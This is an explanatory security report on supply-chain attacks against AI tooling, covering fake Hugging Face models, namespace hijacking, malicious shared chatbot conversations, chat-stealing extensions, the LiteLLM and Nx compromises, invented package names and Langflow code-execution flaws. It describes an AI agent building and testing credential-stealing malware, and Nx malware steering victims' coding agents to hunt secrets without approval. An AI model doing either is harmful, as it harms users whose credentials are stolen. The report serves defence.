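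TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* described malware distributed "to more than 240,000 computers". The attack could have infected that many only if nearly every recorded download came from a different Windows computer whose user then ran the script. HiddenLayer didn't report any confirmed victims, although infostealer victims often don't know how their passwords were stolen.

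Attackers can also fake popularity on a much larger scale. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, described a campaign on GitHub and Hugging Face in which a new malicious repository appeared every 30 seconds, a rate of 2,880 a day. The deception included hundreds of thousands of stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reported that attackers targeted gamers looking for cheats and gave them an infostealer instead. These gamers may never have used a language model. For this kind of attacker, Hugging Face is mainly a well-known website with free hosting, and its name makes a page look more respectable than an unfamiliar domain would.

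Likes and download counts are therefore of little use in judging a new repository. They are somewhat more useful for a model that other developers have discussed and used for a year, because a long public discussion is harder to fake than a short burst of likes and downloads. Even then, they show only that people used the model. The shop's team would have learned more by following the link on OpenAI's website, which led to a different account.

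### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

Pluto Security uncovered a campaign that began in September 2026 and targeted people with more powerful computers. The company found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*. One repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, accounted for 28,412 of the more than 32,000 downloads recorded by 28 October. That is nearly twelve times the downloads of the five poisoned models that Düzgün found a month later.

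The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. People setting up a new server often load a tiny model first to check that everything works, and they have little reason to inspect a model they will soon delete. The server may contain expensive graphics processors. Pluto Security thinks the attacker was targeting operators of Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for running models on such machines.

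The most popular fake contained no model. If the user allowed custom code, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner. The miner ran under the name of an ordinary Linux system process and restarted if someone stopped it. It also removed rival miners, presumably because they would have used the same processors. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. The attacker could therefore still have access to a server after its operator deleted the miner.

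Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints. Within days the attacker published 19 more repositories. A later version included a script for escaping from a container and taking over the host machine. Containers are partly isolated environments in which many servers run their software.

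The scanners on Hugging Face did not flag the most popular fake. According to Antipov, the Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither detected what the Python script would do. That is a weakness, but the script is also difficult to judge automatically because legitimate model repositories contain Python code too, and some of it downloads files or starts other programs.

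Unlike the fake Privacy Filter, this campaign left some evidence of victims. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in Pearl, a cryptocurrency. This income shows that at least some machines ran the miner, but not how many, because a few powerful servers could earn as much as a larger number of ordinary ones. Nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, also started mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

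Pluto Security attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking criminal, based on comments in the code, control servers on Alibaba's cloud service and the hours when the attacker was active. All three are easy to fake or misread, and the person remains unidentified. When the findings came out, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), published on 30 March 2026, describes an earlier fake Qwen2 model, which consisted of a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not finished their checks.

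The size of that fake was enough to identify it. Even the smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and normally takes up around a gigabyte, roughly a hundred thousand times as much as the fake. A person could have spotted this by glancing at the list of files, but a script that downloads models automatically usually doesn't check whether their size makes sense.

### The agent that leaked its operator's keys

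The attackers in these cases appear to have prepared their repositories themselves. But in the November 2026 case that JFrog reported, an AI agent prepared the repository, and the malware ran first on the agent's own machine. ThreatRoundup identifies the agent as ARTEX, a system for carrying out attacks, which was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a company that resells access to models. The leak exposed the operator's keys and the agent's list of tasks, and showed that the agent was running a phishing server and a set of relays for disguising the source of internet traffic.

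JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the malware. Security companies often attribute malware to AI because of the style of its code, which is poor evidence. Here, the stolen data included the agent's own settings and task list, which are better evidence. They don't show who instructed the agent or how closely that person supervised it.

The first fake was named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. It contained custom Python code, two pickle files with the same malware, and a chat template that tried to run commands. Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template by default, so the attack depended mostly on users who allowed custom code or ran older or less secure software.

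The agent used Hugging Face both to distribute the malware and to receive the stolen data. Each copy of the malware collected credentials from the victim's machine and used a built-in key to upload them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face account. An administrator watching for connections to suspicious servers might miss this, because connections to Hugging Face are normal for a machine that runs models.

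After its accident, the agent created nine faulty repositories to test how software would load a tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into pieces. Five hours after the first upload, the account had a new name and offered a second fake, mistral-7b-utterance. This one searched for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform. It contained no pickle file for pickle scanners to check.

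The attack failed, with no known victims. But the agent took only an afternoon to change its approach and produce a second fake that the hub's scanners didn't flag. Deleting repositories quickly would be a fairly strong deterrent if a person had to spend a day on each attempt, but it will be much weaker if an agent can replace them for a few dollars.

### How an abandoned name can become someone else's

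In model namespace reuse, the account name is exactly the one the developer chose, so even a careful developer who might notice that "Open-OSS" isn't OpenAI would see nothing wrong with it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the method in *Model Namespace Reuse* in 2025.

It works because software usually requests a model by account and name. Suppose that the shop uses a model called mail-sorter from a small company, BrightLab:

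1. The shop's developers write "BrightLab/mail-sorter" in their code. Each new server downloads the model from that address.
2. BrightLab goes out of business and deletes its account. Servers with a saved copy keep working, but new downloads fail.
3. An attacker registers the name BrightLab on the hub, since, in a line from Unit 42 that Anvilogic's *Namespace Recycling Leaves Thousands of AI Projects Vulnerable* (2025) quotes, "Anyone can re-register a deleted namespace."
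4. The attacker uploads a different model and calls it mail-sorter.
5. The shop starts another server. Its code, which nobody has changed, downloads the attacker's files.

The failed downloads in the second step might alert the team, but a second version of the attack avoids them. If BrightLab had sold the model to another company and transferred it to the buyer's account, Hugging Face would have redirected requests for the old address to the new one. The shop's software would have kept working, and the team might never have learned of the sale. But if someone deletes the old account, and another person registers its name and uploads a model with the old title, the redirect stops and the old address leads to that upload. SC Media points out that this version is less likely to arouse suspicion because it causes no interruption.

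Whether the new files can run code depends on their format and on the software that loads them, as with any other model. The attacker can also publish a working model with hidden instructions in its chat template, or one that gives worse answers.

The problem spreads when other companies copy model names from Hugging Face into their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI Model Garden and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers choose a model from a list and run it in the cloud. Unit 42 found models in both catalogues whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names, uploaded models containing a reverse shell and deployed them through both catalogues, where their code ran.

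In the attack described in OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, researchers took control of the environments running their own test models but didn't reach other customers' data. The article describes the result as access to "underlying cloud infrastructure", which could sound like a break-in at Google and Microsoft. If a real customer had deployed the same entry, an attacker would have gained the same control inside that customer's own cloud account. The customer might never have visited Hugging Face, and would probably have assumed that Google or Microsoft had checked the model.

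After hearing from Unit 42, Google began checking its catalogue daily for models whose original accounts had disappeared and blocking customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the danger remained for any organisation that "pulls models by name alone". Google's checks don't protect developers whose own programs contain an abandoned name.

Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that could be exposed in this way, though some of the vulnerable references it counted will be in old code that nobody runs. The tests showed that the method works, including on two of the largest cloud services, but the researchers didn't present a case in which criminals had used it.

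In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of Sonatype, a software-security company, called the technique "repo-jacking by another name", since attackers had long taken over abandoned names on code-sharing sites. Some package indexes put an empty placeholder under a deleted name so that no one else can claim it. A model hub could do the same, or could never release the names of accounts that published widely used models. This would inconvenience newcomers who want those names, but that seems minor compared with the risk to everyone whose software still requests models under them. Developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model or keeping their own copy.

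### Fake installers for chatbots and coding tools

People searching for AI apps face the same kind of deception as users of model hubs. The attacker copies a product's website, replaces the download and pays to advertise the copy. In May 2025 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, described a group that had done this with more than 30 fake AI video generator websites, some posing as well-known services such as Luma AI and Kling. A visitor typed a description of a video, watched a progress bar and received a program disguised as the finished clip, which installed malware.

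The group advertised mainly on Facebook. Mandiant examined a sample of about 120 advertisements and found that they had reached more than 2.3 million users in the European Union. That figure counts people who saw an advertisement, and Mandiant warned that not all of them were victims. The malware could infect only those who clicked on an advertisement and then downloaded and opened the file.

Coding agents are even easier to counterfeit because of how developers install them. The official instructions for several of these tools tell developers to paste one command into a terminal. The command downloads a script from the company's website and runs it immediately. An attacker can copy the instruction page and change only the address in the command. Developers see the page they expect, follow a familiar procedure, and may still get a working tool afterwards.

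In March 2026, Push Security, which sells browser security, reported that search ads had led people looking for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copies of its installation page. The command on those pages installed an infostealer. Push Security called the method InstallFix.

The usual advice is to check the website's address before downloading anything. That would work against these pages, but an advertisement above the search results reaches people when they are least likely to check. Attackers have since found a way to put their instructions on the real company's website.

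### Malware instructions in shared conversations

ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users publish a conversation on the AI company's own website and share the link. An attacker can ask the chatbot for an installation guide, steer it into including a harmful command, and publish the result. The page has the website's usual design and looks like the chatbot's own advice, even though the attacker manipulated the answer.

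In December 2025 Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, described an advertisement that appeared when people searched for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The advertisement led to a shared conversation on the genuine ChatGPT site, presented as a guide to installing Atlas on a Mac. The command in the guide installed AMOS, a Mac infostealer.

The American security company Huntress found a similar attack in the same month while investigating an infected Mac. Its user had searched Google for ways to free up disk space, found a chatbot conversation with a polite, well-organised answer, and copied the suggested command into the terminal. A script then asked for the computer's password, checked that it was correct and used it to install AMOS. Huntress repeated the search with different wording and found harmful conversations from ChatGPT and xAI's Grok high in the results.

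The deception lacks several of the usual warning signs. The website's address is correct, and there is no suspicious file to download. The Mac's usual check on unfamiliar apps doesn't stop the attack, because the user enters the command themselves. The best remaining clue is the command itself, but a person who has asked how to clear disk space is unlikely to understand it.

In May 2026 a security newsletter listed by PulseAugur reported that attackers were also using shared Claude conversations to distribute Mac malware. None of these reports includes a reliable number of victims, but Huntress's case confirms that the trick had at least one real victim.

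AI companies could make the attack harder by placing a clear warning above shared conversations that contain terminal commands. They can also delete harmful pages, but an attacker can publish another conversation in a few minutes. Search companies have more control over the advertisements, because they sell them and can check where each one leads before showing it.

### Browser extensions that copy AI chats

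A fake browser extension can steal conversations without installing anything outside the browser. Many extensions offer a chatbot in a side panel or add features to ChatGPT's website, and to do so they ask for permission to read the pages a person visits. An extension with the right permission can copy a conversation from the screen and send it elsewhere, because encryption only protects the text as it travels between the browser and OpenAI.

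OX Security, an Israeli company, reported two such extensions at the end of December 2025. They imitated a genuine AI side panel from the company AITOPIA and had about 900,000 users between them. The extensions asked for permission to collect anonymous usage data, but they collected the full text of people's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of their open tabs, and sent these to the attacker's server every 30 minutes. Google had given one of them a "Featured" badge, which is supposed to indicate that an extension meets high standards.

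In February 2026 LayerX, another browser-security company, found 30 browser extensions posing as AI assistants, with about 260,000 users in total. Their names referred to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other products, but they were built in much the same way. Each displayed a page from the attacker's server as if it were part of the extension, so the operators could change what users saw, and what the assistant did, without sending an update to Google for review. About half could also read messages in Gmail.

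These user counts are a better indication of exposure than the download counts on a model hub. The Chrome Web Store estimates how many browsers have an extension installed, and an installed extension can collect data whenever the browser is open. But the counts can include fake users, and they don't measure how many people had a conversation worth stealing. One such conversation might be enough to harm the shop's team, because developers regularly paste error messages and code into chatbots, sometimes with a password included.

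Browser extensions that don't imitate AI products can also copy AI chats. In December 2025 Koi Security, a company that examines browser extensions and other add-ons, reported that Urban VPN Proxy was collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The extension had about six million Chrome users, who had installed it to hide their internet address. The collection began with an automatic update in July. It continued even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

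## Compromised software packages and build pipelines

Urban VPN's publisher changed its own extension, and the update reached people who had installed the extension long before. A criminal who steals a publisher's credentials can change that publisher's software in the same way. Even if the shop's developers chose their Python packages carefully months ago, a machine that reinstalls them today can receive new code that nobody on the team has seen.

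### How a trusted package turns malicious

To release a new version, a maintainer's computer or build pipeline uploads the files to an index such as PyPI, along with a publishing token that proves the sender has permission. PyPI checks the token but doesn't compare the files with the project's public source code. Anyone who steals the token can therefore upload different code under the package's name, and a developer who reads the public source before installing won't see that code.

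Attackers can also compromise a package through its build pipeline. A pipeline runs many programs besides the project's own, such as testing tools and vulnerability scanners, and these can often read the pipeline's credentials. An attacker who controls one of them can copy the publishing token or alter the package before its release. Pipelines commonly request such tools by a version label, which the tool's maintainers can move to different code. An attacker with the maintainers' access can move the label to malicious code, which every pipeline that uses the label will then run.

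The harmful code may also be further upstream, in a package that the shop's developers don't know they depend on. For example, an agent framework might install LiteLLM. The installer usually picks the newest version that the rules allow, unless someone has pinned the dependency to one exact version.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives in new packages that still have to attract victims, but an attacker who compromises an established package can reach its existing users. The credentials stolen from those users may include publishing tokens for other packages, which the attacker can poison next.

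### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that thousands of projects run in their build pipelines. Trivy needs access to many files, so a malicious copy is well placed to steal credentials.

In late February, an attacker exploited an automated task in Trivy's GitHub repository. The task ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's privileges (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). Anyone could therefore read the project's secrets by proposing a change, even if no maintainer accepted it. The attacker obtained a token for a bot account that helped to run the project.

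Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials. But it didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The group also changed Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step that projects add to their pipelines, so that all but one of its version labels pointed to altered code. That code stole credentials before running the usual scan, so the output looked normal.

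TeamPCP quickly used what it had stolen. The next day it released a worm that stole npm publishing tokens and uploaded infected versions of the packages those tokens could publish, including 28 in less than a minute. On 23 March it altered KICS, another security scanner, and a day later it reached LiteLLM. Trend Micro doesn't think the campaign specifically targeted AI. LiteLLM was valuable to the attackers because it often holds keys for several model providers, but it seems to have been compromised because its developers used a common security tool.

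It is less certain how the attackers got LiteLLM's PyPI credentials. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, told users in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe a malicious copy of Trivy read the credentials during a routine scan. They blame a combination of weaknesses: the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning the version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases.

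Snyk, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attributes the LiteLLM compromise to the altered GitHub Action, but build logs cast some doubt on this. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found no sign that LiteLLM used the Action, and a sample of its pipeline runs from 19 to 24 March had all installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. The malicious Trivy could still have come from a direct download or a Docker image, perhaps on a developer's own computer. Proulx treats the Trivy connection as a working hypothesis.

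There is convincing evidence that TeamPCP was involved in the Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM attacks, although the theft of LiteLLM's token remains partly unexplained. The malware used in all three attacks encrypted stolen data with the same public key, so only someone with the matching private key could read it.

The scanning job had access to more than 230 hidden values, most of which it did not need in order to check code for flaws. Some were ordinary settings, such as cloud region names, but others were publishing credentials, database passwords and keys for dozens of AI services.

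### What the two malicious versions did

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the project's normal release process, so neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the malware in the code for LiteLLM's proxy, its routing server. The malware ran only when a program loaded that code, so a developer who used LiteLLM only as a library could have installed this version without triggering it.

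Version 1.82.8 kept the hidden code and added a file ending in `.pth`. Python reads such files every time it starts, mainly to locate installed code, but they can also contain code that Python runs. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, including the package installer or a code editor's background helper. Python's developers have discussed removing the ability to run code from `.pth` files, but some legitimate software depends on it.

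The malware looked for more than 50 kinds of sensitive data. Besides SSH keys and cloud settings, it collected database passwords, VPN settings, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of commands typed into the terminal. If it found working Amazon credentials, it also used them to request secrets from Amazon's online storage for passwords and keys, so it could steal passwords even from a company that kept them out of ordinary files. The malware sent everything to a domain that the attackers had registered the day before and that contained LiteLLM's name.

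The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines. Programs in the group often have a credential that lets them access Kubernetes. If the malware found one, it tried to read the group's stored secrets and start a highly privileged container on every machine. From the container, it could install a backdoor on the machine itself. Depending on the credential's permissions, an infection in one small service could have stayed there or taken over the whole group.

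The backdoor posed as a "System Telemetry Service" and asked the attackers' server for another program to run roughly every 50 minutes. When researchers checked, the server was returning a YouTube link, which the backdoor ignored. The attackers could have replaced the link with a program at any time, so removing LiteLLM wasn't enough to clean an infected machine.

The installer's integrity check didn't catch the attackers' extra file because it compares each file with the fingerprint listed in the package, and they had listed the correct fingerprint for it.

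A programming mistake exposed the malware. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, an AI research company, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which read the `.pth` file and started another, and so on until McMahon's computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the malware might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

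The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Someone posted a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC, and an hour later the attackers closed it using the chief executive's stolen account. Proulx counted 334 comments under the report, of which 293 were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" Most of the 123 accounts that posted these phrases looked like they belonged to real developers, and some of the accounts were more than ten years old. They had probably been stolen too. The attackers then made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes, exposing the deployment settings of several business customers.

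### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for "about 40 minutes". *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a similar figure from the developer Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports a much longer period, 2 hours 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads, and Snyk estimates about three hours.

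PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI blocked the package. The 40-minute figure also doesn't fit the timeline, because it would mean that PyPI acted at about 11:20, before the public report on GitHub and well before PyPI received its first complaint at around 11:58. A team that relied on the 40-minute figure when checking old logs could wrongly conclude that a LiteLLM installation made 90 minutes after the upload was safe. LiteLLM was more cautious and advised users to check anything installed before 16:00 UTC.

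Most of the gap between the two download counts comes from the different lengths of time they cover, since Hnyk's works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version rules that would have allowed the malicious release.

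The attack didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with the other software it needs. LiteLLM built that image from a list of exact versions and didn't use the compromised PyPI packages, so the new uploads couldn't get in, whether or not anyone had recognised the attack. But a team that built its own Docker image that day and let the installer choose the newest LiteLLM could have included the malware.

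### Who was harmed

Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. On 1 April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a diary for the security training organisation SANS, described this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

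A different criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. According to The Record, Mercor's spokesperson didn't immediately respond to questions about the claim. Criminals often exaggerate what they have stolen to pressure a victim. But the breach itself is well established, and it shows how a compromised package can affect companies that never installed it.

The largest estimate of the damage came in August from the security company CloudSEK (2026), which identified more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations and 434,000 exposed software pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) presents this possible exposure as actual harm in its headline, but the article notes that CloudSEK reconstructed the figures and that they need independent verification.

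The number of pipelines is also more than three times PyPI's download count. That is possible, because companies often keep a local copy of a package and use it in many pipelines. The estimate may also include pipelines exposed in some other way, and it is not a count of successful thefts.

In August 2026, Australian police charged two men they accuse of being "principal participants" in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The group allegedly compromised thousands of businesses, and the FBI said in a July advisory that some had later faced extortion (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*). Both claims cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how many victims used LiteLLM.

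### The second LiteLLM attack

In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, but in October someone used the pipeline itself to build, sign and publish malware. The October attack started with an exposed key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. LiteLLM's developers had noticed the leak in May and removed the file, but they never cancelled the key.

The developers had given that platform a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. They used a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, although they could have created one with narrow permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the old key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave access to every repository.

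According to Wang, the attacker then ran tasks in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more credentials, including tokens from two engineers. The attacker seemed especially interested in keys for AI models. To publish the malware, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The change needed approval, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. They then started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

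The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it by 13:23. This time the official Docker images were infected too, since the same pipeline produced them. They remained available for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Users who stayed on an earlier image were safe, but the version list that had helped in March did not protect those who downloaded the new one.

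The malware again ran whenever Python started. LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the first attack, but attackers got around those changes using one forgotten key to an experimental system.

### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

The August 2025 attack on the Nx build tool began in much the same way as the one on Trivy. According to the Nx team, an outsider could put a command in the title of a proposed change, and an automated GitHub task would run it. The attacker used this flaw to steal the project's npm publishing token and uploaded malicious versions of Nx.

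A script in these versions ran during installation. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other credentials, then checked whether the developer had installed the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools, which usually have permission to read much of the disk. The script prompted the tools to find cryptocurrency wallets and files likely to contain secrets, using settings that stop them from asking the developer for approval.

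An ordinary program could have searched for many of the same files, but its author would have had to list the file names and locations in advance. A language model can work from a general description. Security software may also be less likely to flag a coding agent for reading thousands of files, because coding agents normally do that. However, a model may refuse the attacker's instructions, and some did.

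The malware uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The attacker therefore didn't need to run a server, but anyone who found the repository could copy the stolen credentials. CrowdStrike's count of more than 90 affected customers doesn't show how often the AI search worked, because the script stole credentials whether or not the machine had an AI tool.

### The Mastra packages

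In the attack on the Mastra framework, the hostile code was in a separate npm package that Mastra's packages installed. This required only a new line in the list of dependencies, so inspecting Mastra's own program files might not have revealed any hostile code.

CrowdStrike attributes the attack to STARDUST CHOLLIMA, its name for a hacking group linked to North Korea, but the press release doesn't give the evidence. It also refers to "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks", which is misleading because Mastra is one framework divided into many packages. An attacker who can publish for the whole project can alter them together, so the number 131 partly reflects how Mastra's developers organise their code. An attack on a project with one very popular package could have had more victims.

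CrowdStrike also reports that a criminal group compromised more than 300 software dependencies in a single day during the first half of 2026. In May, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud reached more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the official Python package for Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM avoided the attack because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing that package. The shop's team could reduce its own risk in the same way by removing packages that save only a few lines of code.

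### Package names that AI models invent

All these attacks relied on packages that already had users. An attacker can also register a name that has never belonged to a real project but that a language model is likely to recommend. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Suppose one of the shop's developers asks a model how to sort emails by language, and the answer includes a plausible but nonexistent package called `mail-language-sort`. Installing it would normally produce an error. But if an attacker has seen models suggest that name and registered it first, the installer will download the attacker's code.

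*We Have a Package for You!*, first published in 2024, is the best-known measurement of how often language models refer to software packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the packages named in them with lists of real ones. About 19.7% of the 2.23 million package references were to packages that didn't exist, and these included more than 205,000 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models with openly available weights.

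To exploit an invented package name, an attacker needs models to suggest it again. To test how often this happens, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name appeared every time for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. An attacker could find recurring names by asking a model many ordinary programming questions, without access to the victims' conversations.

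The 19.7% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the test included small models that few developers would choose today. Even in that test, GPT-4 Turbo invented only about 3.6% of its package references. Krishna and colleagues found in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) that models which scored better on a programming test tended to invent fewer packages. In another 2025 test, Sean Park of Trend Micro found that coding agents with stronger reasoning still invented names, but roughly half as many as ordinary models. Neither result gives a reliable rate for the agents that developers use at the end of 2026.

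When an invented package doesn't exist, an agent can notice the failed installation and try something else, so harmless inventions are less of a nuisance. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent has less reason to question it. An agent that only checks whether the package exists would still install it. It would do better to check how old the package is and whether a known project's documentation mentions it.

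Researchers have shown that people and software do use package names invented by AI models. In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security reported registering an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, which models had often recommended although the real Hugging Face tool had a different package name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and installation instructions in one of Alibaba's repositories included it. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, an invented npm package that had spread to 237 repositories through copied instructions for coding agents.

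Both packages were harmless, and their downloads may include automated scans, so these cases don't show how much criminals exploit invented names. Real abuse is hard to identify because a malicious package rarely comes with evidence of how its author chose the name. An attacker might have taken it from a chatbot's answer or thought that a hurried developer would type it. Even a frequently invented name offers far fewer potential victims than LiteLLM, which people were installing about 1,700 times a minute. But registering one is free and doesn't require stealing anyone's token first.

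## Flaws in AI workflow builders and model servers

A serious flaw in a workflow builder or a model server can let an attacker in without a victim's help, whereas an attacker who registers an invented package name has to wait for somebody to install it. A model server is the program that loads a model and answers requests for it.

### Why these servers are easy targets

Users expect to write and run code in a workflow builder, so it can't follow the usual rule that web applications should never run code a visitor sends. In Langflow, anyone with an account can edit the Python behind each box on the screen. The server then runs it without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can reach. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, called this "remote code execution as a feature". Sunkavally found several earlier vulnerability reports about Langflow questionable because they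 seemed to assume that the attacker had already logged in or that the operator had turned login off.

The login is therefore the main barrier between a stranger and the whole machine, and a lot of AI software has none by default. Developers usually try a new tool on their own laptop first, where a password seems pointless and the program may accept connections only from the same computer. Then a colleague wants to use it, or the shop's website needs to send it questions, so somebody changes a setting to allow connections from any network. If the program runs on a rented cloud machine without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then reach it.

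These servers also hold more credentials than most. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes Langflow servers with keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, as well as database connections. The people who set up these servers are often data scientists, who may install security fixes less promptly than the staff who run a company's main systems.

### How checking code in Langflow could run it

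Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, found the flaw CVE-2025-3248 within minutes of opening Langflow's source code. Langflow had a function for checking whether Python code was valid, and anyone who could connect to the server could use it without logging in.

The function first parsed the submitted text, which is harmless. It then tried each import statement to see whether the module existed. Finally, it executed each function definition to see whether Python would accept it.

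Executing a function definition is usually harmless too, because Python runs the code inside a function only when something calls it, and Langflow never called the submitted functions. Sunkavally tried submitting functions with the same names as existing ones, hoping Langflow would call them instead, but that failed.

However, Python runs some parts of a function definition immediately. If a function uses today's date as a default value, for example, Python works out the date when it executes the definition. It also evaluates decorators then, which are lines above a function that change how it behaves, such as by requiring a login. Default values and decorators can contain almost any expression, including one that runs an operating-system command. An attacker could therefore submit a function that did nothing, with a command in its decorator or default value, and Langflow would run the command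 while checking the function.

Sunkavally also found a way to make the server return a command's output in an error message. On a server with login enabled, this could reveal the administrator's username and password.

Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, fixed the flaw by requiring users to log in before they can use the check. A logged-in user can still misuse the check to gain an administrator's powers, but Sunkavally points out that ordinary users can already run code on the server, so it is unclear what separating the two kinds of account is meant to protect.

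The developers had added the fix to Langflow's public code on 5 March, almost four weeks before most users had a release to install, so attackers could have studied it in the meantime. Somebody published a working exploit on 9 April. On 5 May, according to Recorded Future's *Langflow*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

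In June 2025 Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to install Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. This botnet could flood websites with traffic. Other attackers used Langflow for the credential theft and ransomware that CrowdStrike reported. Credential thieves have more reason to seek out Langflow servers than botnet operators, who can use any computer with a good internet connection, because the keys on a server can be worth more than the machine.

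### A second Langflow flaw, attacked within a day

Langflow users can make a workflow public so that people without accounts can run it, as the shop might do with a chatbot on its website. A visitor should only be able to run the workflow that the shop saved. But the server also accepted a workflow definition sent by the visitor and ran any Python in its boxes, a flaw known as CVE-2026-33017. Requiring a login, as Langflow had done for the code check, would have defeated the purpose of public workflows.

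Langflow's advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, Sysdig had set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable servers that record what attackers do. The first attack came at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code then and thinks the attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable function and explained how attackers could inject code.

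Attacks on the honeypots came from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours. The same test came from four of them, running a harmless command and reporting the result. Sysdig thinks one person was probably behind all four. An attacker using another address listed the server's files and tried to install a second program from a server prepared in advance. An attacker using the remaining address copied the environment variables, where Langflow installations usually keep their keys, and searched for databases and settings files. That theft began less than 25 hours after the advisory.

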